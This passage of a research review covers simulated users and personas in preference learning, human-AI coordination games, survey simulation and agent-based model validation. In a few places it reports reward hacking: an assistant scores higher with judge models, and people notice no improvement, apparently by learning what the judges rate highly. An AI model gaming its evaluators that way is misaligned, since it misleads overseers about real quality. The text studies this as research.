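With the plain role-playing simulator, two assistants tied at 88.5 and 88.7, although people clearly preferred one of them. Adding personas to the test opens a gap of 5 points, and the fine-tuned simulator widens it to almost 10. The gap also grows as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator get longer, so a test of one or two turns could miss much of it.

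The test is better at comparing assistants than at showing whether training helped. The assistant trained on plain role-play scored 12 points higher than the starting assistant even with the fine-tuned simulator, yet people noticed no improvement. One likely reason is that the same judges supplied both the training reward and these scores. An assistant that had learned what those judges score highly would do better in every row, whichever simulator it talked to. Developers should therefore test with a different judge as well as a different simulator. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to check its trained assistants against a list of requirements, which reduces the problem, but the judge is still a model.

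Direct measures of a simulator's realism were a less consistent guide to how good the resulting assistant would be. Simulators that matched people in the length and meaning of their messages, and in when they ended a conversation, tended to produce assistants that scored higher on WildBench. Matching people's word length or use of capitals made no apparent difference. The role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation, so their assistants had little chance to learn that an annoyed user may leave.

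All of these results come from small assistants working in English. Suh and colleagues also trained only one assistant per simulator at each size, and the confidence intervals account for differences between participants but not for random variation between training runs. A repeat with an even smaller assistant ranked the four simulators in the same order on WildBench, which makes it less likely that the order was due to chance.

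The simulator was also fine-tuned on people's replies to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As training changes the assistant, the simulator has to respond to behaviour that was not in its training data, and its replies may become unrealistic. Suh and colleagues suggest simulating only a few turns from the middle of a real conversation, or retraining the simulator on new conversations between people and the updated assistant. However, an assistant trained with only one or two simulated turns may never learn that a clarifying question helps later in the conversation.

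### Cooking with a partner

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) had found a similar problem in a cooperative game several years earlier. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for it to cook and then serve the soup, and both get the same reward.

Programs that train against copies of themselves have beaten experts at Go and other competitive games, where an opponent's mistake only helps the program. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a program's plan would earn 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it earns 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the program chooses a plan that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but it earns 1 when the partner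 makes a mistake.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and split the recordings in half. They trained one program to imitate the players in the first half and another to imitate those in the second. The first program served as a training partner and the second as a simulated human for testing. Agents trained with the first program did much better with the simulated human than agents trained with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents.

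In a later test, 60 people each played with only one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation did better than both rivals in three kitchens and about as well as the better rival in the other two. The ranking was mostly the same as in simulation, but the advantage was smaller.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that people adapted to the bad partners. In a narrow, ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained with copies of themselves would often walk only one way round and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, people learned which route the agent always took and kept clear of it. The simulated human could not learn, so it made these agents look worse than they were with real partners. Real people can therefore be easier to work with than simulated ones, though many of the simulated customers in τ-bench were easier than real people.

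Another experiment shows that a method that relies completely on a model of the human can fail badly even when the model is nearly correct. A planning program given an exact model of the simulated human did well in the two kitchens where the team could run it. When it planned with the imitation built from the other half of the data, it got stuck in loops.

### Partners made without human data

Carroll and colleagues suggested another explanation for their result. The imitation played more erratically than the other training partners, so it may have helped by preparing the agent for more situations, whether or not it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, but later work gave it some support.

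In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents separately, each by playing with copies of itself. They saved a version of each agent at the start, middle and end of its training, which gave them beginners, average players and experts with different habits. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all 96 versions, a method they call Fictitious Co-Play.

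In games with 114 people, this agent scored higher than one trained with an imitation of human players, and the participants preferred it. Including less skilled partners in training more than doubled the number of soups made per game in tests with a simulated human, from 4.7 with only expert partners to 10.6 with partners from all three stages.

This result shows that an agent can learn to cooperate with people without seeing any human play, if its partners vary enough. It is not decisive evidence against using human data, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of that data to build the training partner. Carroll and colleagues had about three times as much.

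Training partners that vary in skill may still all have the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of someone who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup, although onion soup earns more. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play ignored this preference and put onions in the tomato soup, which made it worthless. All its training partners had played for the game's points, so it had never encountered other preferences. This is a serious gap for preference learning, which is meant to serve people who want different things.

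Other researchers deliberately vary the partners' habits. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) does this without human data and tests four agents with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, only the paper's own agent did better with these people than an expert human partner did, and the evidence for that was fairly weak (p = 0.045). *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model of possible partners on simulated agents, then fine-tunes it on a small amount of human play.

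### A writing assistant that asks questions

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant on role-playing users and found that it helped people. This is surprising given the later result from Suh and colleagues, who adapted their role-playing prompt from CollabLLM and used the same three kinds of writing task in their human study.

Wu and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini play the user. For document writing, GPT-4o-mini saw a real article from the website Medium, which represented what the user would be happy with, and had to steer the assistant towards it without copying it. To score a reply, the researchers simulated three continuations of up to two more turns and averaged this reward:

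reward = match with the goal − length penalty + interactivity

The match was measured by how much wording the finished document shared with the real article. A judge model scored interactivity. Because the reward depends on later turns, a clarifying question can score well even though it delays the answer.

In the human study, 201 people each wrote a document over at least eight turns with one of three assistants: the one trained on simulated users, the starting model, or the starting model with instructions to ask questions. People finished 10.4% faster with the trained assistant than with the starting model.

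Wu and colleagues also report a 17.6% increase in satisfaction. This appears to mean percentage points, since 56.9% of people rated their document very good with the new assistant, compared with 39.3% with the starting model. The share who rated their document at least good hardly differed, at 91.4% with the new assistant and 88.5% with the starting model.

The assistant that had only been told to ask questions looked more efficient in simulation than it was with people. In simulated document writing, it produced 12% less text per conversation than the starting model, which the researchers counted as more efficient. With people, it took about 6% longer, judging by the reported times. Some participants complained that it kept asking the same questions, and the simulated user may have been more patient with this.

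### A building assistant in Minecraft

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help someone build a house in a version of Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house, so the assistant has to infer it from what the person does. Both get the same reward, which is 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and −1 for each wrong one.

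The researchers recorded 18 building sessions with five people, then compared eight simulated builders. The table shows one builder of each main kind. A lower prediction loss means the simulated builder gave a higher probability to what people did.

| Builder | Prediction loss | House completed after 10 minutes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to earn reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 99 |
| Imitation of people | 1.89 | 41 |
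| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75 |
| Real people | – | 80 |

Imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built far too slowly. Combining imitation with planning made the predictions slightly less accurate but the pace much more realistic. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with each simulated builder and tested it with all the others, much as Suh and colleagues later did with simulated users. The builders that combined imitation with planning seemed to produce the best assistants. A simulator's accuracy at predicting the next action is therefore not enough to show how useful it will be for training.

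The new assistant cut the number of actions the chosen simulated builder needed from 245 to 179. A rival assistant, trained to imitate a human expert helper, cut it only to 241. Real participants then built the same house once for practice and four more times in random order: alone, with each of the two assistants, and with a human expert. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the rival's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. The new assistant therefore did better than its rival both in simulation and with people, although the participants were building assigned houses rather than their own designs.

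### Why some simulated training helped people

The table compares the main cases.

| Study | Simulated person | Source of the reward | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues, plain role-play | Prompted model with a short summary of a real user's goal | Judge models | No detectable gain |
| Suh and colleagues, fine-tuned | Model trained on real users' messages | Same judge models | Preferred 58.1% of the time |
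| Wu and colleagues | Prompted model with a real article as its goal | Match with the article, length and a judge model | Better ratings, less time |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Imitation of five people, combined with planning | Correct blocks | More helpful than the rival |
| Carroll and colleagues | Imitation of human players | Soups served | Better than training with copies in most kitchens |
| Strouse and colleagues | 96 varied partners, no human data | Soups served | Better than training with an imitation |

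Human data in the simulator clearly helps, but some of the successes did not depend on it. Strouse and colleagues used none, and Wu and colleagues used a simulator that had not been trained to write like real users. Role-playing users worked for Wu and colleagues but not for Suh and colleagues. Task type cannot explain this difference, because both groups tested their assistants on the same kinds of writing.

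The reward is a more promising explanation. In the two games, the program could count soups or blocks, so an agent could not get a high score by impressing a judge. Wu and colleagues used a judge for part of the reward but based another part on an article that a person had written. In Suh and colleagues' plain role-play, only other models scored the model-written conversations. But training with the fine-tuned simulator succeeded with the same judges, so a judged reward can still work when the conversations are realistic enough.

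The two writing studies also differed in ways that make them hard to compare. Wu and colleagues used a larger assistant, and their initial training data contained only 500 simulated conversations per task, which gave the assistant less opportunity to exploit the simulator than 100,000 would. They asked people to rate a whole conversation, while Suh and colleagues had people choose between replies at every turn. An assistant that asks a useful question might lose that turn to one that drafts immediately, even if the question leads to a better document.

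A direct test would be to train four copies of one assistant, one for each combination of the two simulators (role-playing and fine-tuned) and the two rewards (judges alone and a match with a human-written document). If people preferred both copies trained with the document reward to the other two, developers could worry less about making simulated users realistic and more about where the reward comes from.

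## Language-model personas in surveys and social experiments

Social scientists have compared simulated people with real ones on a larger scale than most preference-learning researchers have. They give language models personas, have them answer questionnaires or take part in experiments, and compare the answers with those of hundreds or thousands of people. They also separately measure four things that a win rate combines: whether the simulation gets the average answer right, whether its answers vary as much as people's, whether it represents subgroups fairly, and whether it predicts individuals. To find out which of two assistants people prefer, a researcher mostly needs the average to be right, but testing a personalised method requires all four.

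### Averages, spread and subgroups

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced silicon sampling, which replaces a survey's respondents one by one with a language model. They took the details of real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters, turned them into short first-person backstories, and had GPT-3 answer in each person's voice. This gives the simulated sample the right mix of people, even if some groups wrote much more of GPT-3's training text than others. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) puts the tetrachoric correlations between simulated and real answers at 0.90 to 0.94. (This statistic estimates how closely two sets of yes-or-no answers would correlate if each reflected a position on an underlying scale.)

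Politics is an easy case, because a person's party predicts most of their votes. The result shows that GPT-3 had learned how American political groups differ. It is weaker evidence that GPT-3 can predict people's answers to questions that party does not predict, such as which of two chatbot replies is better.

Market researchers have a closer equivalent to ranking methods. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that in 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses, simulated consumers ranked product ideas at about 90% of human test-retest reliability. The model wrote a free reply, and a program turned it into a rating by comparing it with reference statements. But the accuracy of simulated averages can depend on the prompt. In a test on the European Social Survey cited in the same paper, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages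 rose from −0.03 to 0.52 when the researchers added the person's country to the prompt.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT personas rate 11 social and political groups on a scale from cold to warm. The average ratings were close to those in the ANES, but individual ratings varied less than real respondents' did, and the statistical relationships between ratings and personal characteristics were often wrong. Small changes in the prompt altered the answers, and the same prompt gave different results over three months.

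An average of 50 out of 100 could mean that everybody is indifferent, or that half the people love something and half hate it. A bland assistant might satisfy the indifferent population but neither half of the divided one. In extreme cases, simulated answers vary too little to analyse. Lewis and Sauro, in *A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users*, describe an attempt to repeat 14 classic studies with GPT-3.5. Six could not be analysed for this reason, five failed to replicate and three succeeded.

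Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue that language models misportray identity groups and make their members seem too alike. According to Lewis and Sauro's summary, the models may not distinguish what members of a group write from what others write about them. If most text about wheelchair users comes from people who don't use wheelchairs, a model playing a wheelchair user may answer the way an outsider imagines a wheelchair user would.

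Newer simulations still represent subgroups poorly. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), by the same team, reports that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Telling groups apart and satisfying everyone within a group would therefore be easier for a preference learner tested on these respondents than for one tested on real people.

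### Simulations built from interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to give the model enough information to tell individuals apart. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 US adults, asking about their life stories and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

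The researchers put each person's information into a language model's prompt and asked it to answer as that person. They removed any survey answer the model had to predict and any GSS questions that overlapped with the interview. The table shows results from a 2026 revision of the study, which used Claude Opus 5.5 on 150 GSS questions. The last column gives the normalised score, which is each accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency.

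| Source of the predicted answer | Accuracy (%) | Normalised score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0 | 44 |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3 | 75 |
| Model with demographics | 60.4 | 76 |
| Model with survey answers | 69.3 | 87 |
| Model with the interview | 69.4 | 87 |
| Model with both | 72.8 | 92 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5 | 100 |

Predictions based on demographics were almost no better than always guessing the most common answer, while interviews and surveys helped a lot. The full two-hour interview may not be necessary, since accuracy was still 67.1% after the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript. It matters more that the profile contains something relevant to the question. The interviews contained the direct answer to about one GSS question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Dong and colleagues similarly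 found that profiles with little detail often leave out the information needed to predict a person's choice.

The interview and survey did not improve predictions in the economic games, in which people decide, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey. Predicting the sample's average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21.

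Park and colleagues also measured how much the simulated sample as a whole differed from the real one.

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
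| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The second and third rows matter for preference learning. Simulated people's opinions are easier to predict from one another than real people's are, so a few answers reveal the rest. A method that infers a simulated person's tastes from ten questions would probably need more for a real person.

Three of the study's authors co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind, and a fourth holds equity in it. The design and data collection predate the company, but the 2026 revision came after its founding.

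### Digital twins in 19 new studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much less encouraging results from profiles that were also very detailed. A digital twin is a language model given a large amount of information about one real person. The information came from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people, on subjects such as hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation. GPT-4.1, acting as each participant's twin, answered the same questions.

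Accuracy in the next table is 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. A twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5, on a scale from 1 to 7, scores 0.83. The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers have twins that also gave higher answers.

| Source of the predicted answer | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
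| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with the full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Personas built from more than 500 answers were not significantly more accurate than personas built from 14 demographic facts. The answers did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any version was 0.232, with GPT-4.1.

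The twins' averages were also inaccurate. They differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error of a survey of about ten people. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. Accuracy tended to be higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

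Some errors were consistently in one direction. For example, the twins were more willing than people to accept hiring by algorithm and considered targeted advertising less of a privacy intrusion. If simulated users share this bias in favor of technology, they may also rate an AI assistant too highly, as GPT-5.1 did with the customer-service agent in τ-bench.

### How a high normalised score can hide a low correlation

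The original version of Park and colleagues' study, which used GPT-4o, became known for a normalised score of 85%. A simulation can get both that score and Peng and colleagues' correlation of 0.20 on the same question, although the two results sound incompatible.

Suppose 80 people in 100 disagree with a statement, and people repeat their own answers 90% of the time. A program that answers "disagree" for everybody is right 80% of the time, so its normalised score is 89% (80/90), even though it does not distinguish between people. On Park and colleagues' GSS questions, giving everybody the most common answer earns a normalised score of 75%.

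A more informative score starts from the most common answer instead of zero:

(accuracy − accuracy of the most common answer) / (self-consistency − accuracy of the most common answer)

With the 2026 figures, this gives 5% for demographics, 50% for the interview and 67% for the interview and survey together. The last figure is still good, but it leaves much more room for improvement than 92% would.

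The two studies also calculated their main correlations differently. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues calculated theirs across questions for each person, while they calculated their own across people for each question. Suppose Ann rates holidays 7, housework 4 and taxes 1, while Ben rates them 6, 5 and 2. If a simulator answers 6, 4 and 2 for both, its answers have a correlation of 1.00 with Ann's and 0.96 with Ben's. These correlations are high because the simulator reproduces the general preference for holidays over taxes, but it captures none of the differences between Ann and Ben. The correlation across people is the relevant one for a personalised assistant.

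Correlation and accuracy can also improve separately. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics answer 3 and 3, and twins with full profiles answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by 1 point on average, but only the second pair shows who feels less in control. On the actual survey question, the full profile raised correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91.

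The choice of score doesn't explain all of the disagreement. In the 2026 revision, the simulation with both sources matched the person 73% of the time and a generic simulation did so 64% of the time, the opposite of what Peng and colleagues found. The most likely reason is that the studies asked different kinds of questions. The GSS asks about lasting attitudes to politics, religion and family, which an interview or another survey often touches on. Peng and colleagues' twins had to react to new situations, and when Park and colleagues' simulations had to do so in the economic games, richer profiles didn't help them either. Judging a chatbot's reply seems closer to reacting to a new situation, and in PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues found that simulated users predicted individual judgements poorly.

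### Predicting the results of experiments

Social experiments often compare how people react to two messages, much as a test of two assistants compares how people react to two replies. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants and 476 measured effects. GPT-4 responded to each version of the material as a varied sample of Americans, and the difference between its average answers was the predicted effect. Predicted and real effects correlated at 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters. For studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, the correlation was 0.90.

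This is the best evidence in survey research that simulated people can rank interventions. But the predicted effects were systematically too large, as they were in Park and colleagues' five experiments. In one of those experiments, simulations based on demographics showed a significant effect, but real people did not.

Simulated people's answers vary less than real people's, which explains part of the exaggeration. Researchers often express an effect as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so if the standard deviation falls to 0.70 of its real size, the same difference looks 1.4 times as large. That is too small to explain an 8.2-fold exaggeration, so simulated people probably also react more strongly than real people to whatever the experiment changes.

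Because simulations can exaggerate effects, a human study planned from one may recruit too few people. Suppose the true effect is 0.1 standard deviations and the simulation overestimates it 4.9 times, as in the best case above. The researcher would recruit about 65 people per group, but would need about 1,570 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A laboratory that uses simulated raters to decide how many real ones to hire could make the same mistake.

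Simulations also seem worse at predicting who will respond to an intervention than whether it works on average. *The AI interviewer* summarises a study in which Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The simulations reproduced 76% of the main effects, meaning overall differences between conditions, but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. In a comparison of two assistants, one being better overall would be a main effect, while experts preferring one and beginners the other would be an interaction.

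Training on human data can improve these predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies left out of training, the best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% better. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. It reached 75.2% accuracy on the GSS, more than Claude Opus 5.5 did without such training.

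### Simulated people are too rational

Fine-tuning did not correct the errors in economic games, however. Park and colleagues found that the simulations' average choices were closer than people's to the choices that would earn a player the most money, and richer profiles made no measurable difference. The fine-tuned model erred in the opposite direction, contributing too much to others.

Peng and colleagues' twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly, even when their human counterparts did not, and more often chose answers that showed a good grasp of numbers. They did not show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse version of one option makes the original more popular, or the compromise effect, in which people favour an option because it lies between two extremes.

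These faults especially matter for tests of preference learning. A learner that assumes people have a stable score for each option would do well with twins whose choices do not depend on what else is available. With real people, it could mistake the effect of a third option for a genuine preference. Tests on language models can therefore be partly circular, like tests on a scripted teacher, even though nobody programmed the models to choose by the learner's formula.

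### Memorised studies and familiar questions

A model may correctly predict the result of a well-known experiment because the result was in its training data. Peng and colleagues found signs of this with the default effect, people's tendency to stick with whichever option is already selected. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new version.

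The unpublished studies collected by Hewitt and colleagues show that memory of specific results cannot explain all of the successful predictions. A model can still draw on similar experiments it has read about, but this is a legitimate way to predict, and human experts do it too. Memory is hard to rule out in tests on older material. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which evaluates twins on classic tasks, acknowledges that nobody outside the companies that developed the models can tell whether the models saw the tasks in training. Models may also have seen public preference datasets in training, so a simulated annotator that matches the human labels in an old dataset may do worse on new ones.

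Simulated opinion polls show a similar gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested a system called THESEUS. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their employer, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so its commercial interest is the opposite of Simile's.

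A model cannot have memorised the result of an upcoming election. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that synthetic surveys missed the margin in 14 Senate races by a typical 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls on the same day. With so few races, the difference could be partly luck. The 8.3-point error looks worse next to the 2.1 points on Trump's approval than next to the 6.4 points for real polls.

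### Choosing a prompt after seeing the results

Researchers who simulate people make many choices that they may not report. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of them: the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, how much demographic detail the prompt contains, and how the model answers questionnaire items. With only three options for each, a researcher could run 81 versions of the same survey. Even changing the order in which a prompt lists the same facts about respondents can move an overall estimate by ten percentage points or more.

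This makes it easy to find a version that matches human data by luck. He et al. took this risk when they picked the best of 64 settings, and Dubois et al. took a similar one when they tuned the noise in AlpacaFarm. It is safer to choose the prompt using one set of people and questions and report results on another.

More computation does not necessarily make synthetic samples more faithful to people. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a fast and a slow way of generating a sample with GPT-5.4. The fast method was at least as faithful as the slow one, but both produced samples that differed meaningfully from the human samples.

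### Current models against simple statistics

The 2026 benchmarks compare language models with statistical models that contain no language model. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave 37 models a combined score for how well their answers reproduced the patterns in a psychological questionnaire. The best scored 0.81, while a statistical model fitted to other people's answers scored 0.82 and real answers from the same people scored 0.89. A follow-up with 47 models, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), found that in most product lines the newest release scored lower than its predecessor. However, each sample had only 100 people, and a second human sample showed that with so few people the test could not reliably distinguish the best models from real respondents.

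Park and colleagues got a similar result for individuals. A standard statistical method, given each person's demographics and other survey answers, predicted 72.6% of their GSS answers, almost exactly as many as Claude Opus 5.5 did. The statistical method had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions, which the language model was not given.

Language models do better when the aim is to predict which way groups differ. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got the direction right 82.9% of the time and Opus 5.5 80.9%, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. A small purpose-built model that runs on a laptop reached 84.3%, but these questions came from the same survey families as its training data. On new questions, the Claude models were more accurate. About 3 or 4 in every 100 of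 their answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with about 5 for the small model.

*Plausible but Not Valid* concludes that language models are good enough to predict the direction of an effect in a pilot study, but it recommends statistical models for deciding how many people to recruit and does not support replacing a human sample. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) says validity depends on the intended use, and treats simulating a realistic population and predicting individuals accurately as separate goals. A statistical model needs human answers to the same or similar questions, which a developer won't have for an entirely new kind of assistant. But a developer who already has ratings from many users can easily fit one, and should check that a simulated user predicts new ratings better than the statistical model does before relying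 on it.

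## What agent-based modelling learned about validating simulated people

Survey researchers usually simulate people one at a time. In an agent-based model, many simulated individuals follow rules and affect one another, and the modeller studies how the group behaves as a whole. Economists, ecologists and sociologists have argued for decades about how to validate such models, and much of what they learned applies to synthetic humans in preference learning.

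Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation is a famous example. Households from two groups live on a grid, and a household moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Even if every household would be content as a local minority, the grid can end up divided into large separate areas for each group.

Modellers separate three tasks. Verification means checking that the program does what its author intended. Calibration means setting the model's adjustable numbers, such as the share of similar neighbours a household wants, so that the output fits data. Validation means checking that the model is accurate enough for its purpose. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) call this standard operational validity in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

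A good fit after calibration does not validate a model, because the modeller chose the parameters to produce that fit. For example, Dubois and colleagues tuned the noise in AlpacaFarm until overoptimisation appeared.

### Different rules, same outcome

A segregated city could result from mild preferences like those in Schelling's model, or from banks and landlords who keep one group out of certain districts. A map of who lives where cannot show which explanation is right, but a ban on discrimination would help much more if the second is right. Modellers call this problem equifinality. Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007), in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, point out that it affects every science, since several models can be consistent with the same data.

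In preference learning too, different populations can produce the same total. Suppose 70% of the choices in a test favour short answers. In a uniform population, everybody has the same mild preference and picks the short answer 70% of the time. In a divided population, 70 people in 100 always pick it and the other 30 never do. A simulator that assumed either population would match the 70% total. But personalisation would achieve nothing in the uniform population, while in the divided one it could raise the share of people who get the answer they prefer from 70% to 100%. Asking everybody the same question twice would distinguish the two populations, because people in the uniform one would repeat their answer only 58% of the time, while people in the divided one would always repeat it.

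### Traders who bid at random

The best-known demonstration of this problem comes from experimental markets. In a double auction, buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade happens when the two meet. Each buyer privately knows what the item is worth to them, and each seller privately knows what it costs them. The market's efficiency is the total gain from its trades divided by the largest gain possible. Markets with human traders usually come close to 100%, and economists had tended to credit this to people's pursuit of profit.

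Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that bid at random. Ladley (2012) describes the design in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Each market had 12 traders, and the researchers tried five sets of values and costs. One kind of program picked any price from 1 to 200. The other also picked at random, but buyers never bid more than the item was worth to them and sellers never asked for less than their cost. Neither kind could remember or learn. Efficiency was about 90% with the unrestricted programs and close to 99% with those that avoided losses, the same as with graduate business students.

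Gode and Sunder did not believe the result at first. Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that the strategy took one line of code, and that they spent months looking for errors. They found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

A small example shows why avoiding losses helps so much. Suppose two buyers value an item at $100 and $60, and a seller with no costs accepts the higher of their random bids. If each buyer bids anywhere between zero and their own value, the $60 buyer wins 30% of the time, which wastes $40 of the possible $100 gain, so efficiency averages 88%. If both buyers draw their bids from the same range, the $60 buyer wins half the time and efficiency falls to 80%. The no-loss rule also makes expensive mistakes rarer, since a buyer who valued the item at $20 instead of $60 would win only 10% of the time.

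An economist who validated a model of human traders only by market efficiency therefore couldn't have ruled out that people bid at random, though other patterns do rule it out. The price figures below come from Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, and the rest from Ladley's review.

| Pattern | People | Random traders who avoid losses |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Close to 99% | Close to 99% |
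| Standard deviation of prices within a trading period (median) | 1.70 | 8.53 |
| Traders' profits over successive days | Drift slightly towards the levels that theory predicts | No drift |

Gjerstad and Shachat also tested a simple program that learns from earlier bids which prices the other side is likely to accept. Its median was 1.74, almost the same as people's.

Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute Gode and Sunder's interpretation. Gode and Sunder treated the no-loss rule as a budget limit that the market imposes, and concluded that efficiency comes largely from the market's structure. Gjerstad and Shachat reply that no real market could enforce such a rule, because the organisers don't know what an item is worth to each buyer, so refusing to trade at a loss is part of the traders' behaviour. The objection is sound, but it is still surprising that these markets needed nothing else from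 their traders to be efficient.

### When unrealistic individuals are good enough

Some questions can be answered with very crude simulated people. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005), in *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, used data from the London Stock Exchange to test a model in which traders place orders at random. The model explained most of the variation across stocks in the gap between the best buying and selling prices.

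Other questions need more than random traders. Cliff and Bruten's *Zero is Not Enough* shows that random traders' average prices can be far from the theoretical price when supply and demand are asymmetric. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduces the efficiency result and finds that it depends on a detail of the market rules that earlier researchers had overlooked.

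When GPT-4o simulated users in PRISM-X, it recovered the overall ranking of the assistants but predicted individuals poorly. That may be good enough for choosing one assistant for everybody, but not for testing personalisation.

Preference-learning researchers could also adapt the random trader as a baseline by rerunning a comparison with a mindless annotator, such as one that always picks the longer answer. If the methods rank in the same order with this annotator as with an elaborate persona, then a match between that order and the one found with real people is very weak evidence for the persona.

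### Ways to narrow down the rules

Many sets of rules can reproduce any one pattern, but few can reproduce several at once. To address this, the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues described pattern-oriented modelling in 2005. The modeller tries to reproduce several patterns at different levels, such as the behaviour of individuals, the structure of groups and totals for the whole system. One of their examples is a model of beech forests, designed to reproduce both the patchwork of young and old areas and the layers of foliage. Modellers could then check it against features they had not used to design it, such as where the largest old trees stand.

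That last step is a form of holding out data, which means testing a model on evidence the modeller did not use to build or calibrate it. This is harder with language models because, as Larooij and Törnberg warn, the training data may already include published research on the pattern.

In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller varies the assumptions and checks whether the conclusion changes. The number of combinations grows quickly. A model with five settings and ten possible values for each has 100,000 versions, and each version may need several runs to allow for chance.

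Windrum and colleagues compare three ways of combining calibration and validation in economics.

| Approach | Order | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect calibration | Validate, then calibrate | Choose some well-established facts, and keep only the settings that reproduce them |
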